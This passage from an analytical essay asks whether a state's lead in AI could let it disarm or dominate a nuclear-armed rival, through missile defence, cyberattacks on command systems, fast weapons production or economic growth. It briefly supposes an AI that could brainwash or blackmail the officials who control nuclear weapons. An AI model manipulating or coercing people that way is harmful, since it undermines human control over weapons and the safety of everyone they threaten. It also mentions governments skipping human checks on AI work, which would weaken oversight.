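| None | 90% | 10 | 0.003% | Practically zero |
| 95% | None | 5 | 0.6% | Practically zero |
| 95% | 50% | 2.5 | 8% | Practically zero |
| 95% | 90% | 0.5 | 61% | 5% |
| 95% | 99% | 0.05 | 95% | 74% |

A first strike or missile defence alone is unlikely to let an attacker escape unharmed, but the two combined might. If the United States fired four interceptors at each incoming warhead, its 44 interceptors would run out after eleven warheads. That would barely reduce an attack with Russia's full arsenal, but it would be more than enough if only five warheads survived a first strike. This is why Russia and China object to American defences even though they could not stop an all-out attack.

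The 61 per cent chance of losing no city assumes that the defence stops nine warheads out of ten, and it still leaves a 39 per cent chance of losing at least one city. The American Physical Society expected American defences to remain poor for the next 15 years even against North Korea, the only attacker it considered, firing no more than ten missiles at a time with one warhead on each. At least one submarine would probably survive a first strike, and it could launch more warheads than 44 interceptors could handle. Like a dummy truck, a decoy that fooled the defence once would probably fool it every time.

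### Would a blocked state find another way?

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon accepts for the sake of argument that AI might make missile defence perfect, but argues that nuclear weapons do not have to travel by missile. A state could put them on underwater drones, or smuggle small ones into the rival's country and hide them there. He suggests that if traffickers can get huge quantities of drugs across a border, a government could do the same with a bomb.

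Fearon's main example is Russia's Poseidon, a very large nuclear-powered torpedo designed to cross an ocean on its own and destroy a coastal city. In 2002 the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had limited both countries' missile defences. Fearon thinks this and the American defences that followed helped persuade Russia to develop Poseidon. Vladimir Putin announced the weapon in 2018 and said in October 2025 that Russia had tested it under nuclear power.

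Poseidon would get past any number of interceptors in space. Even at 100 knots, it would need about 32 hours to cover 6,000 kilometres, but retaliation does not have to be quick.

Poseidon is much less useful against a disarming first strike. Only a few specially built submarines can carry it, and an attacker could destroy them in port or follow them at sea. Some analysts suspect Russia may plan to leave the torpedoes on the seabed instead, but it would then need a reliable way to send them orders. The torpedoes also threaten only places near the coast.

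Hidden bombs deter a rival only if it believes they exist, but once it does, it will search for them and may treat them as an act of war. Their owner would also have to trust a few agents abroad with a nuclear weapon. Fearon's argument is therefore a strong objection to the idea that a perfect missile shield would make a country safe, but it does not show that every state could switch to another method in time.

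A rival would at least see thousands of new satellites going up years in advance, though it might miss better software for recognising decoys.

### Could a cyberattack stop the order?

Retaliation depends on a chain of people and machines. Satellites and radars detect an attack, officers assess the warning, and a leader decides what to do. The order then goes out in code to crews, who check that it is genuine before they launch. If an attacker could break this chain, the weapons might survive the attack but never be fired.

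Governments were preparing for the loss of command and communications long before AI, because a nuclear attack would also destroy headquarters and telephone lines. Much nuclear command equipment is air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to the internet. Some of it has been too old to connect easily. Until 2019, the US Air Force used eight-inch floppy disks in a system that sends messages to its nuclear forces. Fearon expects states to isolate these systems more strictly if AI makes cyberattack more dangerous. Radio links can't be air-gapped, but he suggests protecting them with strong encryption and random codes printed on paper.

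Redundancy means that the order to retaliate can travel by several routes, such as cables, satellites, aircraft and very-low-frequency radio. If an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of cutting each of four independent routes, the chance of cutting all four is about 66 per cent. A flaw shared by all four would make the attacker's job much easier, so the routes also have to use different equipment.

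Delegated authority lets subordinates act when orders cannot reach them. Each British prime minister writes a letter to the commanders of the country's missile submarines, telling them what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. The letter is kept in a safe on board, where a cyberattack cannot delete it. But as with Brodie's independent commander, someone could start a war without permission.

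These protections work best against remote attack. An air-gapped system still needs spare parts, software updates and people to run it. Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, reached an Iranian uranium enrichment plant that was not connected to the internet and damaged about a thousand centrifuges. Fearon also admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people in charge of the weapons, though he thinks a world with such an AI would have worse problems.

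### How much could AI add to a cyberattack?

Fearon writes that software already helps attackers break into military systems, and he expects more capable AI to speed this up. In the 2025 version of OpenAI's scale for such risks, a model reaches the "Critical" level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help.

Even a highly capable AI model would need a way into a system with an air gap, meaning one that is not connected to outside networks. One of the few ways in is a supply-chain attack, which corrupts software or equipment before it reaches the victim. Success against ordinary company networks would be weak evidence that AI could break into nuclear command systems, which have air gaps, unusual equipment and guards. Nobody has published a test in which an AI system broke into a nuclear command system, and a government that had run such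 a test would probably keep it secret.

Failure would also be more serious in a cyberattack on nuclear forces than in ordinary cybercrime. A criminal who gets in three times out of ten can try again, whereas an attacker that fails to disable a nuclear force may have revealed its plan. Defenders can use the same AI to find and repair their weaknesses. Fearon thinks that if both sides had equally good AI, neither could be sure its own equipment would work, which might make both less willing to start a war. A large gap between them would probably be more dangerous. The leading state might remove every intruder from its own networks and disable its rival's communications. That would help it greatly in a conventional war, though Fearon does not know whether this scenario is realistic.

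### What would follow a blackout?

A communications failure leaves the weapons intact. In October 2010, a hardware fault cut off launch crews in Wyoming from 50 nuclear missiles for about 45 minutes, but the Air Force said it could still have sent the launch command from an aircraft. An attacker that caused such a failure would have to take advantage of it before engineers restored contact. The effects of an attack on the weapons themselves could last longer, but the attacker would have to reach many separate machines, and the owner could eventually repair or replace them.

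Even a short communications blackout could help a larger attack succeed. A one-hour blackout would last longer than a land-based missile's flight, so it could prevent the victim from launching its silo missiles before they were hit. It would not destroy submarines at sea, whose commanders might have authority to fire if they lost contact with their government. A commander who was cut off could not easily tell a cyberattack from the first minutes of a nuclear war, so the blackout might provoke retaliation.

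## How long would an AI lead have to last to disarm a rival?

To disarm a nuclear-armed rival, a state with better AI would have to use it to produce working satellites, drones, missiles and interceptors before the rival could protect its forces. While the leader is turning a better AI system into forces that are ready to use, the rival can hide its weapons, add more of them or find another way to retaliate. If the rival finishes first, the leader will end up with a force designed to destroy an arsenal that has since changed.

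### From a better model to a working force

A new weapon goes through at least six steps. The table shows how long each might take for a large system such as a network of tracking satellites. The numbers are illustrative and based on the assumption that each step ends before the next begins.

| Step | Without AI | AI speeds up mainly the thinking | AI also speeds up the building | What still takes time |
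|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 24 months | 3 months | 1 month | Experiments on real materials |
| Design | 24 months | 3 months | 2 months | Choices between conflicting needs |
| Testing | 24 months | 12 months | 3 months | Flights and sea trials |
| Factories | 24 months | 12 months | 6 months | Construction, machine tools, electricity |
| Deployment | 36 months | 18 months | 6 months | Parts, launches, shipyards |
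| Training | 12 months | 6 months | 3 months | Exercises with crews and commanders |
| Total | 144 months | 54 months | 21 months | |

In the middle case, AI makes research and design eight times faster but the whole programme less than three times faster. Even if research and design took no time, 48 months of work would remain. AI can help with the later steps by catching mistakes before manufacturing, so fewer tests fail. It can't shorten a rocket's flight to orbit, and engineers can trust a simulation only as far as real measurements support it.

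The US Navy's Polaris programme shows how fast a determined government can move without AI. The Navy got approval to build the missile in December 1956 and sent the first submarine on patrol in November 1960. It saved time by cutting open an attack submarine already under construction and inserting a missile section. But Polaris only had to survive and hit cities, while a disarming strike needs several new systems to all work together the first time.

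### Two years ahead, or six months

Suppose the leader gets an AI system capable of this work, and the rival gets an equally good one either two years or six months later. If the rival does nothing until then and needs another 12 months to protect its forces, its response time is the lead plus 12 months, which is 36 months in the first case and 18 in the second. The leader has a chance to strike only if its build time is shorter than that.

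| Lead | Rival gets equal AI | Rival's forces are safe | Leader needs 54 months (ready 1 July 2034) | Leader needs 21 months (ready 1 October 2031) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | 1 January 2032 | 1 January 2033 | 18 months too late | 15 months in which to strike |
| Six months | 1 July 2030 | 1 July 2031 | 36 months too late | 3 months too late |

On these numbers, a two-year lead is enough only if AI speeds up construction as well as research, and a six-month lead is never enough. The example also favors the leader, because a rival can do much to protect itself without better AI. In the fastest case, the leader starts launching satellites on 1 January 2031. If the rival noticed the first launches and took six months to cover its roads and build dummy trucks, it would finish three months before the leader was ready.

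A leader that already owns the hardware could have more time than the example suggests. If its satellites are in orbit and its missiles are in service, it might need only a month to install better software for analysing satellite pictures. With a six-month lead, it could then have up to 17 months before the rival's forces were safe. That software would only help to find the rival's weapons, though, and the leader would still need enough missiles in the right places to destroy them.

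### Could AI make the build time very short?

Hydrogen bombs, long-range missiles and multiple warheads came one after another during the Cold War, so the United States and the Soviet Union each had time to adjust to the other's progress. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay posted on an online forum, asks what would have happened if the United States had finished its long-range missiles in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers and had no nuclear submarines. The temptation to strike first would have been much stronger. A government that automated its military research might jump years or decades ahead, and its rival would face many such advances at once.

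The essay still concludes that an AI lead would "probably not" be enough to disarm China, because China has its own AI industry and could use the time its weapons gave it to improve them. Russia and the smaller nuclear states would have more trouble responding, since they have little AI of their own. Building a missile defence would also take years, and even the Trump administration's optimistic estimate for Golden Dome was three.

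Pimpale expects hardware costs to fall tenfold by the mid-2030s, even without progress in robotics. One reason is that defence companies pay extra for staff with security clearances, whereas a government would have to clear an AI system only once and could then run as many copies as it liked. If he is right, the leader could afford several huge projects at the same time. But lower costs don't guarantee faster delivery. Even if using AI for paperwork cut the cost of a rocket engine to a tenth, the factory would still need time to build the engine and a free test stand to fire it on.

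Robots that build more robots could remove some of these delays. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, considered this possibility in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). The best humanoid robots cost about $100,000 each, and the price would fall as factories made more. If the robots' earnings paid for new robots, their number might double within months. Even faster copying is physically possible, since fruit flies can double their total mass in less than a week, but engineers may not be able to match it. Nobody has yet built a machine that can make a complete copy of itself from raw materials.

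In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill divide such an expansion into three phases: AI directs human workers, then machines reproduce themselves, and finally machines build things atom by atom. They also discuss whether a state could lose the race to AGI but win the race to industrial dominance. That would matter here because how long it takes to build things depends on factories and shipyards as well as on models, and China already makes more than half of the world's steel.

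### How fast could the factories multiply?

The most detailed estimate comes from Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*. Binder used American government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others to work out how much steel, electricity and machinery each industry needs to produce more. Assuming that robots and chips replaced human workers and that the economy reinvested its output, he calculated that the economy could double about once a year, even with the production methods of 2017.

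At that rate, Binder notes, a two-year head start would mean four times the production. But this applies to an automated economy that is already running. Starting from today's factories, he expects total output to take several years to double. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. If generation grew at a steady rate over the first four years, a country with a two-year head start would have only about 41 per cent more electricity than it started with (2^(2/4) ≈ 1.41).

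Growth is therefore slowest in the first years, when the leader would have to use its advantage. Binder also expects investors rushing to build automated factories to bid up the price of machinery and construction labor, which weapons makers would also need. A government could put its own orders first, as the United States did in the Second World War, but that would leave less machinery for expanding the economy.

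### Why organisations may be slow

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that many delays come from people, because the different parts of a military want different things and each knows things the others don't. A brilliant adviser can't remove these conflicts. Fearon thinks AI's most important military effect may be on the country that makes its weapons industry far more efficient than anyone else's, and that whether a country can do this probably depends more on its society and government than on its AI.

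Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist who wrote another chapter of the collection, assumes that major economies, militaries and national leaders would need more than a few years to adopt AGI widely. A disarming strike, however, might not require wide adoption. The Navy gave Polaris its own office with special priority, partly so that the programme could avoid the usual procedures. A secret AI weapons programme might avoid them in the same way, but it would eventually have to hand its weapons to the people who would use them.

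Machines could replace many of those people, which would shorten training. Fearon points out that the attack would then depend on much more hardware and software, any of which could fail. The leader might have to use the time saved on exercises to test these systems.

### Would the rival notice in time?

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, argues that the size of the gap in capability is what matters, so building a superintelligent system one week before China would not by itself make the United States supreme. Delaney thinks the change will probably take months to years, which would give China time to notice and respond. China might not see the danger in time if the change went much faster, and the United States might never get far enough ahead if it went much slower.

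China could still misjudge the situation. Delaney notes that many influential people there seem to doubt that today's kind of language model will lead to superintelligence. Spies might find out what an American company has built but would have a harder time learning what it will make possible.

Pimpale expects states to react even before the leader finishes its projects. They may build more weapons and rely more on launching them at the first warning. This would be dangerous, but it would give the rival a head start on its response. That head start may not last if the leader can build weapons as cheaply as Pimpale expects.

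### How far ahead are the leading models?

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the American government body that tests AI models. It gives American and Chinese models the same tasks, then estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together, using a method from school examinations. The chance that a model solves a task is 1/(1 + e^(d − a)), where a is ability and d is difficulty, so the chance is 50 per cent when the two are equal. CAISI then checks when the best American models reached the same ability as a given Chinese model.

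In May 2026, CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested, performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. The tests DeepSeek chose for its own report suggested a lag of only two months. The eight-month lag corresponded to a large difference in ability. By CAISI's estimates, GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, would have had about a 93 per cent chance of solving a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro had a 50 per cent chance of solving.

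The table adds later results from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) and from the research group Epoch AI, including a figure for hacking ability from its *Open-weight models*. Epoch AI compares open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed ones. The comparison is not strictly between countries, but many of the best open-weight models are Chinese.

| Comparison | Lag | Source |
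|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall | About 8 months | CAISI, May 2026 |
| GLM-5.2, overall | About 6 months | CAISI, July 2026 |
| GLM-5.2, hacking | About 4 months | CAISI, July 2026 |
| Best open-weight models, overall | 4 months on average | Epoch AI, since January 2026 |
| GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI, October 2026 |

The size of America's AI lead over China depends heavily on the test. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported in July that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had beaten leading American models at coding the parts of websites and apps that users see. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by British and American government testers, reported that the model was much weaker at hacking. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average,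 while the best American models completed 28.5. Neither test measures the ability to design a weapon.

Other estimates suggest that the gap may be larger or may grow. *How far behind are open models* estimates that open models lag by almost twice as much as public tests show. Ahmed (2026) reported in November in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the Chinese lag could reach nine months. None of these estimates comes close to two years.

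The lag might grow if the United States stopped sharing its best models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China six to seven months behind but estimates that it would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American companies so closely. Chinese developers can now train on American models' answers and copy methods that have already worked. A government that used its best AI to prepare a disarming strike would probably keep that AI secret, so the longer lag may be the more relevant one. In the illustration above, a 14-month lead would give the rival a response time of 26 months. The leader would then have five months to strike if it could build everything in 21 months, and none if it needed 54.

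Lags in model quality also don't reflect how many copies each side can run. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts US AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's. Even if both countries had equally good models, the United States could run many more copies for military research. Public tests can't measure systems that companies or governments keep private.

In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead of China would be far enough. Nobody had a clear answer. It is hard to judge whether a lead of any given number of months would be enough for a disarming strike without estimating how long the capability for that strike would take to build.

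### Could automated research turn months into years?

A short lead would matter more if AI took over AI research. Suppose this made research ten times faster, and the rival reached the same point six months later. By then, the leader would have made as much progress as it would have made in five years at the old pace. It might have designs that the rival couldn't yet understand, but it would have had only six months to build anything.

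AI already does much of the routine work in AI research. Binder writes that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code, and Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Claude models had written more than 80 per cent of the code it merged in May. Neither report measures how much faster the research goes. If coding took half of a researcher's time and AI reduced that to nothing, the research would go at most twice as fast, because the other half would take as long as before.

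No developer has yet shown a sustained doubling of the overall pace of AI progress. Binder himself thinks current systems are not close to matching human workers generally, and his attempts to automate his own job have failed. Progress could still become much faster, but a government that counted on this would be relying on a speedup nobody has observed.

### How long did nuclear leads last?

The United States was ahead of the Soviet Union in three of the most important nuclear technologies by between three and seven years.

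| Technology | United States | Soviet Union | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fission bomb test | July 1945 | August 1949 | About 4 years |
| First test of a two-stage hydrogen bomb | November 1952 | November 1955 | 3 years |
| First submarine with 16 missiles that it could fire underwater | November 1960 (on patrol) | November 1967 (in service) | 7 years |

The length of a lead depends on what counts as catching up. The Soviet Union tested a less powerful kind of hydrogen bomb in August 1953, nine months after the American test. It launched a ballistic missile from a submarine in 1955, before the United States did, but its early missile submarines carried only two or three missiles and at first had to surface to fire them.

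Soviet spies had obtained a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb by mid-1945, and the first Soviet bomb was close to a copy of it. The Soviet Union still needed four years to make the bomb, because it had to find uranium, build a reactor and extract the plutonium. A rival that stole a leading AI model could start using it much sooner if it had enough chips. But if the model designed a new weapon, both the rival and the original owner would still have to build it.

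A rival also doesn't have to match every weapon to keep its deterrent. The Soviet Union had no equivalent of America's Polaris submarines for seven years, but it had bombers and land-based missiles, and even in 1961 American planners could not promise to destroy them all.

This history could be a poor guide if AI produced several new weapons at once and cut the time needed to build them to less than two years. Without such a speed-up, today's AI leads look too short to disarm a rival, since the United States could not safely disarm the Soviet Union even with leads several times as long. A leader may also misjudge how much time it has. If the United States had trusted its mid-1949 intelligence estimate and started a four-year programme that summer to exploit its nuclear monopoly, it would have lost the monopoly within weeks.

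## Could economic growth from AI give dominance while nuclear deterrence holds?

A state that cannot disarm its rival might still outgrow it. Suppose two countries have equal economies, and AI lets one grow by 30 per cent a year while the other grows by 3 per cent. After ten years, the first economy would be 13.8 times its original size (1.3^10) and the second 1.34 times (1.03^10). The faster-growing country would then produce about 91 per cent of their combined output.

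Gaining dominance this way would require a very large gap in growth that the rival fails to close for a decade. If the rival got the same AI after two years and then also grew by 30 per cent a year, the leader's share would stop rising at 61 per cent. With a lag of eight months, the gap CAISI found between Chinese and American models in May 2026, it would stop at 54 per cent.

### How AI could speed up growth

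A company can buy another machine, but it usually needs another worker to run it, and an economy cannot manufacture workers. AI and robots that could do any job would remove this limit. A country could then turn its output into more labour, which would produce more output.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, showed that standard growth models predict accelerating growth if machines do all the work. Twice as many machines can then make twice as many goods. Some of the machines also do research, and their discoveries make every machine more productive. Doubling the number of machines therefore more than doubles output, so each doubling comes sooner than the last.

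Economic growth from AI can give dominance only if research keeps yielding enough progress to sustain that growth. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), this requires the supply of automated research labour to at least double each time the total research effort so far doubles. If the supply rises by only half, each round of progress adds less research labour than the next round needs, and growth slows. AI also has to keep improving at the tasks where it lags, or the people who still do them will slow down everything else.

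### Why most economists expect much less

Jones and Tonetti (2026) argue in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that automating most of an economy may do surprisingly little for growth. They call a task a weak link if production cannot do without it. Even if software reads every scan instantly, a hospital can operate on only as many patients as its surgeons have time for.

How much AI raises output depends on how easily more of one task can make up for a shortage of another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, which means that substitution is very hard. Suppose AI takes over tasks that account for a share *s* of costs and can do an unlimited amount of them. Total output then rises by a factor of (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)). If *s* is one third, their rough figure for all mental work, output rises by less than 20 per cent. With σ at 0.5 it rises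 by 50 per cent, and with σ at 0.75 it more than triples. The result is therefore very sensitive to σ, which nobody has measured in an economy run by AI.

If AI took over tasks that account for 95 per cent of costs, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) were 0.3, output would be about 3.6 times as high. After that, output would grow only as fast as people got better at the remaining 5 per cent. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the last task left to people will be checking the AI's work. A government in a race might be tempted to skip that checking.

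Jones and Tonetti also ran two simulations of future growth, and they warn that the results are preliminary. If automation continues at its historical pace, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If machines improve everywhere as fast as they have in computing, growth approaches 10 per cent by 2040 and explodes before 2060, unless some tasks always need people. But this faster simulation starts at 4.2 per cent in 2020, about twice the American economy's actual growth rate at the time.

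In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists and AI experts to forecast American growth. The median economist expected 2.5 per cent a year. Even if AI surpassed people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030, the median economist expected only 3.5 per cent in the late 2040s, and the median AI expert 5.3 per cent. Economists pointed out that electricity and computers took decades to raise productivity, and that shortages of energy and chips could slow AI down. But the economists' combined forecasts for the same scenario still implied about a one in ten chance of growth above 8.4 per cent.

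The 30 per cent in the opening example is near the top of the published range. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) takes that figure from Aschenbrenner, who thought such growth possible by the end of this decade, and contrasts it with the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate, equivalent to about 0.12 per cent a year. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) also predicts growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, arguing that automation will come sooner than Jones allows.

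The table shows what each growth rate would do to two equal economies if the rival grew by 3 per cent a year.

| Leader's annual growth | Basis | Leader's share after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | Median economist, if AI advances rapidly | 51% |
| 5.3% | Median AI expert, if AI advances rapidly | 55% |
| 10% | Whole economy automates as fast as computing | 66% |
| 30% | The most optimistic forecasts | 91% |

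Only the last row gives anything like economic dominance, and no large economy has grown that fast for a decade. China averaged about 10 per cent in its fastest decade, with the advantage of being able to copy technology that other countries had already invented.

### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

Tom Davidson examined this question in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025). He assumed that AI could do both mental and physical work, and set aside whether other countries would use force to stop the leading country.

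Under ordinary growth, a country that starts twice as rich as another stays twice as rich if both grow at the same rate. Davidson argues that after AGI, larger economies might grow faster because they could build more labour. In his formula, output after *t* years is Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is the starting output and *k* is a constant, so the growth rate is always *k* times current output.

Suppose the larger economy initially grows at 10 per cent a year and the other, half its size, at 5 per cent. After eight years, the larger economy is five times its original size and the smaller one 1.67 times. The larger one's share of their combined output has risen from 67 to 86 per cent. After ten years, the formula gives the larger economy infinite output, which is impossible, so the formula can describe only the period before energy, materials or ideas run short.

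Davidson then considers why this might not happen. Countries trade, so the relevant size is that of the whole trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and if the other three quarters traded freely with each other, they would outgrow it. A leader therefore needs more than half of world output to start with. Davidson thinks a lead in AI could take the United States to about 70 per cent, by analogy with Britain's rise during the Industrial Revolution. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

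Cutting off trade would also hurt the leader, since no country can make advanced chips by itself. In one of Davidson's illustrations, a sudden end to trade cuts output everywhere to a third of its previous level. The leader would still be ahead afterwards and, if it was growing fast enough, would soon recover.

Davidson takes the spread of technology more seriously. Rivals can copy inventions, train their own AI on the answers of the leader's AI, and take apart any robot they can buy. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by helping foreign factories build the new machines. If the US government stopped them, it would make the country poorer in the short run. Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to keep its technology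 to itself. He thinks this would most likely be led by an American bloc that extends today's controls on chip exports to authoritarian countries.

One reply to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* on the forum LessWrong argues that secrets would be easier to keep once AI systems did all the research, because no human would know anything worth stealing. This may be true of designs inside a data centre, but rivals could still learn from a robot that the leader has sold.

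### North Korea and the nuclear auction

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that even a leader with ten times its rival's output would still have no real military advantage if the rival had nuclear weapons. Before nuclear weapons, a country's safety depended on how its forces compared with its enemy's, and therefore on its population and wealth. A country like North Korea, with about 2 per cent of China's population, would have been helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. With nuclear weapons, it can deter an invasion without an ally's protection.

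The economic gap with North Korea is much larger than the one in the opening example. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the American and South Korean economies together are about a thousand times the size of North Korea's. Even so, the two countries have little ability to make it do things it strongly opposes. He added that sanctions, cyberattacks and information campaigns have a very mixed record against nuclear-armed states.

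Nuclear weapons are only part of the reason why nobody has invaded North Korea. The country survived for more than fifty years before its first nuclear test in 2006. It had an alliance with China, and as Fearon notes, its conventional weapons can do terrible damage to Seoul. Even so, the case shows that a vastly richer enemy can fail to get its way.

Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, in which the stronger side can throw the weaker one even if it cares less about winning. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A state that is losing on the battlefield can still raise its bid, so how much each side cares about winning matters at least as much as its strength.

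The earlier brinkmanship example shows how such an auction works. A state that valued winning at 10 and feared a loss of 70 would accept up to a 12.5 per cent chance of nuclear war. If its poorer opponent values the same dispute at 40, because its government might fall if it lost, and also fears a loss of 70, it would accept up to 36 per cent (40/(40 + 70)). The richer state should therefore give way first. Growing tenfold would not make the richer state care more about the dispute, and it might even accept less risk, since it would have more to lose.

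Great wealth could also pay for ways around deterrence, such as missile defence. But on the rough figures given earlier, even much cheaper orbital interceptors would cost more than thirty times as much as the missiles they stopped. If the leading country and its rival spent the same share of their output, the leader could not afford enough interceptors to stop its rival's missiles, even if it were ten times as rich and however fast it could build.

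### Gains below the nuclear threshold

Nuclear weapons protect only what a state would risk nuclear war to keep. A much richer rival could therefore concentrate on everything else. Strategists have worried about this since the 1960s and call it the stability-instability paradox, an idea usually traced to the political scientist Glenn Snyder. If both sides are confident that neither will start a nuclear war, they may feel freer to fight smaller ones. Arms Control Wonk (2010) quotes Jervis's version, that as the balance becomes more stable at the level of all-out nuclear war, it becomes "less stable at lower levels of violence". *Revisiting Strategic Stability*, from Japan's defence research institute NIDS, reports that many analysts see the paradox at work, or likely to arise, between NATO and Russia and between the United States and China.

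The paradox favors the side with the stronger army. Kapur (2005), in *India & Pakistan's Unstable Peace*, argued that the paradox does not explain the fighting in South Asia. Pakistan has the weaker army, so if nuclear war seemed very unlikely, it would be more careful for fear of an Indian counterattack. On his account, Pakistan could support limited attacks on Indian territory because India feared that a strong response might lead to nuclear war. An AI leader with a far stronger army would be in India's position. It would want both sides to believe that a local war would not become nuclear, while its poorer rival would have reason to make nuclear war look more likely.

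The leader could use its advantage to win local wars, a form of what Hendrycks and colleagues call subnuclear dominance. Fearon mentions the danger that China might use AI-improved targeting to disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. But he expects such AI to favour defenders once both sides have it, because attackers have to cross open ground where better sensors can find them. Wealth and technology don't guarantee victory either. Winter-Levy points out that the United States had far more of each than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan and still lost both wars.

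The leader could also advance in steps too small to justify nuclear retaliation. In the auction example, the poorer state would accept a 36 per cent risk of nuclear war to keep something worth 40. If the leader took it in ten slices worth 4 each, the poorer state would accept only about a 5 per cent risk to keep any one slice (4/(4 + 70)). China used a similar approach in the South China Sea between 2013 and 2015, when it built about 3,200 acres of artificial land on disputed reefs. The United States objected, but no single addition was important enough to justify a war.

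Slicing works less well once the victim sees the pattern, because the victim may then care more about the next slice as a sign of others to come. The victim can also station soldiers in the attacker's path. The American garrison in West Berlin was far too small to defend the city, but the Soviet Union could not have taken even a few streets without killing Americans.

### Allies, supplies and unclaimed resources

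The leader could use its money to win over other countries. If it had 91 per cent of the two rivals' combined output, 1 per cent of its output would equal about a tenth of its rival's entire output, so it could outbid the rival almost anywhere. China has already used its wealth this way. In 2023 Honduras switched diplomatic relations from Taiwan to China after asking Taiwan for more aid.

Countries that joined the leader would have to wonder whether it would exclude them next. Davidson imagines a world of 100 equally rich people in which 51 form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. He thinks a shared ideology or binding promises might prevent this second split, but a country worried about exclusion might prefer to keep selling to both rivals. A rival that lost its allies would be weaker but still armed.

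A leader that made most of the world's robots, chips and medicines could refuse to sell them. This is a powerful weapon because production has weak links, and one missing part can stop a whole factory. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, warns that damage to a single link can be very costly. But the poorer state may also control a link that the leader depends on. After China restricted exports of rare-earth magnets in April 2025, some foreign car factories had to stop production within weeks. Superhuman AI might find a substitute quickly, but the leader would still have to manufacture it.

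Resources that nobody owns offer the largest gains in the long run. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. Davidson suggests that a country with a temporary lead could make it permanent by taking most of the solar system's energy and materials. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars states from claiming territory in space, but since 2015 American law has let companies keep what they mine there. Davidson is unsure whether the first country to arrive could take a larger share of these resources than its share of the world economy.

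A rival would be very unlikely to start a nuclear war over a mine on the Moon or the deep seabed. But it could still attack satellites, mining ships or launch sites, and the leader could not invade it to stop the attacks. Such attacks would be most likely if the rival believed the resources would eventually enable the leader to disarm it.

### Which goals could wealth reach?

The table gives a rough judgement of what a state ten times as rich could achieve against a rival that can still retaliate with nuclear weapons.

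| Goal | Main method | Could the richer state achieve it? |
|---|---|---|
| Win over neutral states and some of the rival's allies | Aid, investment and access to AI | Probably |
| Take most new resources at sea and in space | Arriving first with more machines | Possibly, if the rival does not attack them |
| Slow the rival's economy | Refusing to sell vital supplies | Partly, since the rival may refuse too |
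| Take a disputed island or strip of border | Local war or small steps | Sometimes |
| Make the rival give up a province it considers vital | Threats or invasion | Unlikely |
| Overthrow the rival's government | Invasion | Not without risking its own cities |

A state that achieved the first four goals would be the most powerful in the world and could largely ignore its rival's wishes in most other countries. But it would not have a dominance-type advantage, because it could not impose its will on the rival itself.

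A nuclear-armed government can fall without being invaded. The Soviet Union had tens of thousands of warheads when it gave up Eastern Europe in 1989 and broke up two years later. Its weapons didn't help it revive a stagnant economy or hold on to republics that wanted to leave. Historians disagree about how much American pressure contributed, but competition with a much richer rival made the Soviet system's failures harder to bear. A leader in AI whose economy grew far faster than the American economy did during the Cold War might put its rival under much greater strain.

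But the United States did not decide when the Soviet Union would collapse or what would replace it. Russia kept its nuclear weapons, and in 2022 it invaded Ukraine even though the United States was still far richer.

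## Could AI give dominance through persuasion or better judgement?

Deterrence depends on leaders' will to retaliate as well as on weapons that can survive an attack. The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, for example, could have fought for Eastern Europe in 1989 but chose not to. Silos and submarines protect only the weapons, so a state that could persuade its rival's leaders not to retaliate would not have to find their submarines.

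In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller notes that some advocates of AGI expect it to provide tools that can "manipulate and reprogram adversary political systems". Such predictions often conflate three claims: that AI might change what a rival's public believes, that it might influence or compromise the rival's leaders, and that it might plan and negotiate better than they do. Only control over the leaders would directly prevent retaliation, and there is less evidence for that than for the other two.

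### What the persuasion experiments found

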